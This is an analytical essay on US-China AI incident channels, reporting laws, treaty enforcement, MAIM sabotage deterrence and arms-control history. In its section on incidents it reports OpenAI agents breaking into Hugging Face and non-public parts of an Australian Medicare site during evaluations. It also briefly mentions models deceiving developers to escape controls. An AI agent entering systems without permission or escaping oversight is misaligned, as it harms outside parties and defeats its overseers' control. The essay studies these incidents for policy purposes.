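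The United States and China have had less success reaching each other after incidents. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The two presidents had had a direct line since 1998, but for hours senior Chinese officials did not answer American officials' calls. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

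Better equipment would not have changed either outcome. In 2001 the officials who could have answered probably lacked the authority to say anything until their leaders had decided on a position. In 2023 China was sending a message by refusing. It had already suspended several military contacts in August 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. American officials tend to see crisis lines as protection that should work regardless of the state of relations, while many Chinese officials worry that such lines make the United States more comfortable about operating close to China's coast.

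### What a working line needs

A warning can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never got to the radar crews. A line between governments therefore needs a named recipient at each end who is on duty at all hours and knows whom to tell. That person also needs the authority to give at least a holding answer, such as "we are investigating and have not ordered an attack", without waiting for the leadership to meet.

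Regular tests of a hotline show that the equipment works and keep the staff in practice. Routine messages do this too, and they make calls less alarming than they would be if the line were used only in a crisis. For example, since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range missiles.

Governments also have to agree on what they will report. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of certain events that could risk nuclear war, including an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and signs of interference with missile warning systems. The World Health Organization's rules are more detailed. A government must notify the organisation within 24 hours if a disease outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it may spread to other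 countries, or it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

In an AI version, officials could ask whether an agent entered a system without permission, whether the system was abroad, whether the agent is still running, and whether somebody could mistake its actions for an attack by a state. Two yes answers would again require a report. Officials could answer within hours, before they understood why the agent had acted.

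### The channel announced in September 2026

At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 September 2026, the White House announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China. According to its fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the channel, and the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The official Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical on these points, but puts the exchange "in November". It also records that the two militaries will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

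The word "next" makes sense because the two trade delegations had already discussed AI, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported four days earlier. Trump had said before the summit he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), so nobody expected the talks to limit its development.

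China's foreign ministry cautiously supported the AI dialogue with the US. In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, it said it respected the American preference for the term "super intelligence", but it did not adopt the term. On 28 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the UN should have the central role in governing AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* also lists subjects that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thought the talks could cover, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

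In prepared remarks on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as serious or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

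| | Moscow–Washington line | US-China AI channel, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | Head of government, through staff on duty | Not announced |
| Tests | Every hour | Not announced |
| Events to report | Listed in a 1971 agreement | "Serious incidents", undefined |
| Time from agreement to opening | About ten weeks | No opening date announced |

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an hour-long meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. They discussed AI, and Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Korea Times had suggested in September that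 the promised exchange might be this summit. But in his interview the day after the summit, Bessent presented the understanding on military decisions as the main result on AI, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included that understanding. None of these reports mentions a session of the dialogue or says that the channel had opened.

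Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent worked with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng to set up the channel. Both are senior enough to get an answer from their leaders, but they are economic officials, and neither runs an office that monitors for cyberattacks around the clock. The channel would need a second, more technical pair of contacts for that.

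Three days before the leaders met in November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The meeting went ahead despite the tension, which is mildly encouraging after 2023. A better test would be whether China answers a call during a dispute over Taiwan.

### Nine days and 84 days

Two incidents in 2026 show how long a warning can take even when the communication line causes no delay. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

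The delay came from the difficulty of identifying the attacker. Hugging Face could see the attack but could not tell who was behind it. OpenAI had the records but did not connect them to the attack until a week after it ended. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have spent nine days facing about 700 cooperating agents, by the evaluation organisation METR's later count. Calling Washington would not have helped much, because the US government had no way to know who was responsible. It might have honestly denied any American involvement, and once the truth came out, China would have had good reason to doubt its next denial.

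The other incident involved Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with data on the public health insurance scheme. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of the site during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

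| | Hugging Face | Medicare site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Target knows of the intrusion | By 16 July | By 10 September |
| OpenAI traces it to its agents | 20 July | By 10 September |
| Time from the start | 9 days to attribution | 84 days to notification |

The two Medicare dates don't show how much of the delay OpenAI spent finding the intrusion and how much it spent deciding whom to tell, but the Hugging Face case allows a rough division. For the first 32 days, OpenAI had not yet traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so it may have had little reason to search old training runs for break-ins. After 20 July it had a strong reason to search them, but the Australian government still waited another 52 days to be told.

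### Who has to report, and to whom

Before one government can warn another, someone has to discover the incident, link it to an AI model and tell their own government, which then has to decide to share it. Suppose a company takes 30 days to discover an intrusion and three to report it, its government takes two days to decide, and sending the warning takes one minute. The warning would arrive after about 35 days. A faster communication line would save less than a minute, while halving the discovery time would save 15 days. If the attack is still going on, the warning also has to arrive while the other government can still respond.

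Reporting laws mostly cover the middle of this chain.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers, to the EU's AI Office | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, up to 15 for other harm |
| California law | Large frontier developers, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
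| New York law, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Frontier developers, to the Commerce Department | 72 hours |
| Chinese rules on network incidents | Operators of the affected network, to the authorities | One to four hours for major incidents |

These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. Requiring companies to keep complete logs of what agents do on the internet, and to search those logs regularly, would therefore help more in a case like Medicare than shortening the deadline from 72 hours to 24.

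Legal definitions leave another gap. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to escape controls. An incident in which an agent got into a statistics website and hurt nobody would probably not qualify, although a foreign government might well want to know about it. The Chinese deadlines are much shorter, but they apply to the victim of an incident. Beijing would learn quickly of an attack on a Chinese network, but it would not learn from these reports that a Chinese model had broken into an American one.

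Reports to a state emergency office or a European regulator also don't reach the White House automatically, and none of these rules requires a government to inform another country. OpenAI could contact Australia, an American ally, directly, but an American company whose agents had broken into a Chinese ministry would have strong legal and political reasons to go through Washington first. For that case, the United States needs a federal reporting duty and an official responsible for deciding within hours whether to use the line.

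### Accident or attack

A government that is told an incident was an accident has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose it initially thinks an accident is 70% likely. If an attacker would send the same message as readily as a government that had a real accident, the estimate stays at 70%. If 80% of governments with a real accident would send a prompt warning but only 20% of attackers would, receiving one raises the estimate to about 90%.

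Warnings are more convincing when they contain something an attacker would not want to give away, such as the addresses the agents are using, the passwords they have stolen or a way to shut them down. But these details might also reveal how the developer's systems work. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. The two governments could agree on a standard form before an incident, so that nobody has to decide under pressure what is safe to share.

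Attributing a cyberattack is harder when anyone can download the model used in it. In November, Bessent said that criminals or others were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne, whose report did not identify the attackers. If someone in a third country runs a Chinese model on rented computers to carry out an attack, both the model's developer and Beijing may be unaware of it. An incident channel could still be useful for asking China to help investigate, but China's silence would not be evidence that it was responsible.

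Warning early produces false alarms. If a channel carries 100 alerts a year and only two matter, recipients will become slower to read them. Raising the threshold for sending an alert reduces false alarms but delays the serious alerts, because most incidents look minor at first. Separate grades of message would help. A government can easily withdraw "One of our systems may have escaped" if it turns out to be wrong, but "Your system is attacking us" could start the crisis the channel is meant to prevent.

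Companies and governments also have selfish reasons to keep quiet. Suppose that reporting an accident costs a company 10 in lawsuits and lost customers, and saves it 2 because the victim helps to contain the damage. The company is 8 worse off for reporting, even if the report saves the victim 50. If there is a 30% chance that someone will discover the accident anyway, the penalty for silence has to be at least 27 to make reporting worthwhile. If lenient treatment of companies that report promptly reduced the cost of reporting from 10 to 4, a penalty of 7 would be enough.

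Governments are also tempted to hide incidents. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for almost three days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could harm other countries. The speed suggests that incident reporting is easier to agree on than limits on the technology, at least after a disaster. But the convention lets countries choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement might contain a similar exception for military systems. Unless the memorandum between the American and Chinese militaries filled that gap, neither country would then have to report the accidents that the other was most likely to mistake for an attack.

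## How violations are punished and how agreements end

When a government is convinced that another has broken an agreement, any punishment it chooses will usually harm its own interests too.

The simplest response to a violation is to match it, for example by resuming work that both sides had stopped. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows a country that suffers particularly from a serious breach to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. A government can also withdraw benefits, such as shared technology. Sanctions go further by hurting the violator in areas unrelated to the agreement, such as banking. Force is the last resort, and the UN Charter permits it only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

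### When forgiving pays better

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each state threatened to race forever if the other cheated. Racing brings each state 1 per period instead of the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so a state that has cheated can offer to return to restraint, and its victim gains by accepting. If a state expects its victim to accept, the threat gives it no reason not to cheat.

The threat is more believable if the victim gains from carrying it out. Suppose the cheater has to hold back for one period while the victim races, and then both hold back again. The victim gets 5 in that period instead of 3, so it doesn't want to forgive. A state that cheats gains 2 but loses 3 one period later, so the agreement holds if the discount factor is at least two thirds. The original threat needed a discount factor of only one half, but nobody had a reason to carry it out.

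This willingness to punish makes an agreement renegotiation-proof, and it is harder to achieve in a large group. In the earlier treaty example, a country that holds back loses 3.5 and gives every country 1. Suppose one member cheats, and the treaty then requires it to hold back for a period while all the others race. Each punisher gets a payoff of 1, from the violator's restraint.

| Members | Each gets by forgiving | Each gets by punishing |
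| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 96.5 | 1 |

Four members would carry out the punishment and five would not, which gives the same limit of four as before.

A treaty of 100 countries could instead appoint three of them to punish violators. The three would be willing to punish, because each would get 97 by racing and 96.5 by forgiving. The violator would lose 3, more than the 2.5 it gained by cheating. But the other 96 countries would also lose 3 each, or 288 in total, while the three punishers would gain only 1.5 between them, so the 96 could easily pay the three to forgive. Large agreements therefore need punishments that hurt the violator without hurting everyone else.

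### Chips as leverage and as a grievance

Withholding advanced chips is one way to punish a violation, but it costs the seller money. Nvidia made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips to China and its region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

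The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and each side has since tightened and relaxed its controls in response to the other.

| Date | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Widens chip controls | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| October–November 2025 | Suspends a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year | Suspends new rare-earth controls and the minerals ban |
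| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case licences for some chips | |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Threatens countermeasures but extends the minerals pause |

The 2025 truce worked much as one would expect in a repeated game. According to The Telegraph India's *Trump and Xi announce pause on rare earth controls*, Scott Bessent confirmed that Washington had suspended its rule in exchange for China's pause on rare-earth controls.

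In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It had previously presumed that it would deny licenses for these exports. The Federal Register text caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The government also took 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. A government that earns money from sales has another reason not to withhold the chips as a punishment.

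The November 2026 rule, by contrast, requires export licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It targets data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an IFP estimate that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

Export controls give the United States leverage only if China expects relief from them in return for doing what the United States asks. They did not work this way at the September summit, where US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his side had excluded all national-security export controls from the negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

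Congress may soon make relief harder to offer. By 3 December, congressional leaders had approved adding three bills to the annual defence legislation, which Congress had not yet passed. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, another would require location tracking for exported chips, and the third would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. The Business Times argues that the bills would prevent a future president from trading the controls away.

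Writing a punishment into law makes it more believable, but it makes the promise to lift the punishment less believable because Congress has to agree. Suppose China loses 4 a year by joining an AI agreement and gains 10 from access to chips. If China is sure the president can restore access, the agreement is worthwhile. If restoring access depends on Congress, and China thinks Congress has only a 30% chance of agreeing, the offer is worth 3 and China refuses.

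The controls may also matter less each year. The Korea Times cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of China's domestic AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%. But these figures leave out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they overstate China's self-sufficiency.

Beijing considers the controls a wrong against China. In June its commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing them "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In November it said the new rule broke understandings between Trump and Xi. If Beijing considers the controls part of the truce and Washington does not, they can disagree about whether the United States has violated it.

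China has held back so far. On 24 November it extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) notes that China could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire. It quotes a Chinese scholar who calls this option a "re-escalation switch". The threat is serious because China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

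Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, proposed in Persuasion that countries that ban superintelligence should use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the ban. These measures could work against a country that buys its chips from members. They would be much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

### Threatened sabotage

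Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that knowing this would keep any state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can devastate the other even if the other strikes first.

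Responding before a rival's superintelligence is running answers Hunter Ash's objection that nobody can retaliate afterward. It also avoids the problem of forgiveness, because a state that expects to lose its independence would suffer more by letting the project continue than by taking a considerable risk to stop it.

Suppose a state gains 10 if its bid for dominance succeeds and loses 4 if it fails. The threat of sabotage deters the bid if sabotage has more than a 71% chance of succeeding (10/14). Suppose also that a rival would lose 10 if the bid succeeded and has a 75% chance of stopping it. Sabotage then reduces the rival's expected loss by 7.5. If the rival would lose 100 in a war, it should sabotage the project only if the chance of starting one is below 7.5%. If it is 30% sure that the project is a bid for dominance, that limit falls to 2.25%.

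*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. It cites precedents including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against those of Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states are willing to sabotage dangerous projects, but not that the threat of sabotage deters anyone from starting one. North Korea built its bomb despite the operations against it. The targets were also weaker than their attackers, whereas the United States and China could each do great damage to the other.

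Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI progress. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the key assumption that rivals can detect a certain level of progress and intervene early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems. Anthropic's four-month delay in releasing Mythos shows how much progress a developer can make before outsiders see it. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone recognises a nuclear attack. AI research has no equally obvious point at which ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance.

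*Against racing to AGI* prefers deterrence to racing because deterrence slows both sides down. But it warns that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes. The security developers need to prevent theft could therefore make MAIM more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead, so states are likely to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. They want measures to stabilise this situation, and the original MAIM proposal suggested making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside the centres. According to the Longterm Wiki, supporters also see MAIM as a basis for later verification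 agreements.

This answers the charge that MAIM is reckless better than the charge that it won't work. States may well want to stop a rival's project, but they may not notice it in time. If they agree to the inspections needed to notice it, they will already have much of what a negotiated limit requires.

### A secret violation

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then expanded its own secret programme. From the mid-1970s, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

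The first public sign of a violation came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980 but could not prove a violation. Much stronger evidence came in October 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the convention had taken effect.

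Other governments had no good way to punish the Soviet Union for violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969 and didn't want them back, so it would not respond by building its own. The Soviet Union could veto any action by the Security Council. The convention is still in force, but for most of its first two decades it did not restrain the Soviet Union, one of its most important members.

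An AI agreement would be harder to cheat on secretly than a ban on germ weapons, as long as frontier training needs something like 100,000 chips. A germ weapons programme can fit into buildings that look like vaccine factories. Research on better algorithms is easier to hide than a large training run, though, and a defector might again be the first reliable source of evidence.

### An open exit

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985. After the IAEA's samples did not match North Korea's 1992 declaration, the agency asked to inspect two suspicious sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

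The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, claiming it had already served all but one day of the required notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme five days after the test and 45 months after the exit.

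North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors was a warning sign almost ten years before it finally left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An open exit at least creates common knowledge, so other governments don't have to argue about whether something has happened. But they would have less time to respond if a country left an AI agreement. North Korea still had to produce more plutonium and build a working bomb, whereas a country leaving an AI agreement could restart training on chips it already owned.

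### Expiry without a replacement

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. They extended it for five years in 2021. Inspections had stopped by then, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. In 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump was noncommittal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

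American officials said a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense because China was building up its arsenal. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Trump also claimed the treaty was being "grossly violated".

Some cooperation continued. On the day New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed to resume high-level contact between their militaries. Their negotiators agreed that new talks should begin quickly, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September, after those six months had passed, the Kremlin said the talks should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

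On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi jointly declared that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China, with more than 600 warheads, wants the United States and Russia, with over 5,000 each, to make deep cuts before it accepts limits, as Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

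The loss of inspections was an early sign here too, almost six years before the treaty expired. An AI agreement would probably be more vulnerable to ending this way. Governments would want short terms because the technology changes quickly, and each expiry would reopen the question of who must be included. An agreement between the United States and China might become as hard to renew as New START if a third country caught up with them.

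### Rules that technology overtook

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, but the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried.

The United States tested a missile with several independently aimed warheads in August 1968 and began deploying such missiles in 1970. Its Minuteman III carried three warheads, so 550 launchers could deliver 1,650. The Soviet Union began testing its own version in 1973, and its largest missile eventually carried ten. Both countries could thus keep to the freeze while adding thousands of warheads. In June 1979 they signed a treaty that limited missiles with multiple warheads, but the US Senate never approved it.

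Before signing the 1972 agreement, American leaders were reluctant to give up a technology in which they were ahead, but their lead lasted only a few years. A government might likewise keep its best method for improving AI out of an agreement and soon face a rival with the same method.

AI agreements are especially vulnerable to this problem. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by two thirds a year, a fixed limit on compute allows the equivalent of three times as much training after one year and 27 times as much after three. The parties could tighten the limit through a process like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, but they would have to agree on what the new limit should measure.

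### Retaliation for a violation that did not happen

Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, but its obstruction of UN inspectors made it look guilty. The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002.

In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages that did not account for some of its old weapons. American officials treated the gaps as evidence that Iraq still had them. Over the next few months, the inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Hans Blix, who led the inspections, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the remaining work would take months. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded on 20 March. American-led investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had not had the stockpiles.

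The early signal was a set of incomplete records from a government that other countries already distrusted. An AI agreement would be more prone to this mistake because inspectors might be unable to account for old or smuggled chips, and an AI agent acting without orders could look like part of a secret state programme. In the example of imperfect checks above, only about 27% of alarms were real. Under MAIM, a government that mistook a false alarm for a bid for dominance might attack a country that had kept its promise.

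### When one exit leads to another

When one party leaves an agreement, staying can become less worthwhile for the others, because they are now holding back while one more rival isn't. Suppose five powers have an AI agreement, and each exit lowers the value of staying by 1 for every remaining member. While all five are members, staying is worth 0.5 to A, 1.5 to B, 2.5 to C and 3.5 to D. The fifth power, E, then leaves after an election.

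Staying is now worth −0.5 to A, so it leaves too. B then gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it also leaves, and C and D follow for the same reason. If the other members had given B an extra benefit worth 1, B would have stayed after E and A left, and so would C and D. Helping a wavering member can therefore make sense even if that member contributes little.

A badly written exit clause can let one country end a treaty for every member. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and any of the five could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan, which resented having a lower limit than the United States and Britain, gave notice on 29 December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

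In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a successor treaty that limited battleships to 35,000 tons but let them build larger ships if an outsider did. In early 1938 Japan refused to say what it was building, and in June the three countries raised their limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was building the Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. The clause allowed the three countries to respond to Japan while keeping limits on each other. An AI agreement could similarly let its members raise a compute cap by a fixed amount if an outsider exceeded it.

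A notice period gives the other members time to persuade a country to stay or to prepare for its exit. In one version of Gan's model, the leader needed two months to restart, so three months' notice would be long enough, provided the departing country kept its promises and admitted inspectors until the last day. One day's notice, as North Korea gave in 2003, would be almost useless.

Review dates let members update old rules before anyone leaves over them, but if members fail to agree, some agreements stay in force and others expire. The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. New START allowed only one extension of up to five years, so keeping binding limits after that required a new agreement. An AI agreement could put expiry dates on numerical limits but make the duty to admit inspectors permanent, so that a dispute over the next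 compute cap wouldn't also end inspections.

Graduated penalties reduce the harm from false accusations. Suppose the penalty starts at 1 in the first month and doubles every month until the accused country proves its compliance. An honest country that does so after two months loses 3 in total, while a country that keeps cheating for six months loses 63. The threat of a small first penalty is also easier to believe, because the punisher gives up less by imposing it.

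A fast violation, however, may be over before the penalties become large. A country that needs five months for a breakout would face penalties totalling 31, which would not deter it if it valued the breakout at 40. Mild first penalties suit late reports and missing records, but unauthorised frontier training would need a heavy penalty from the first month.
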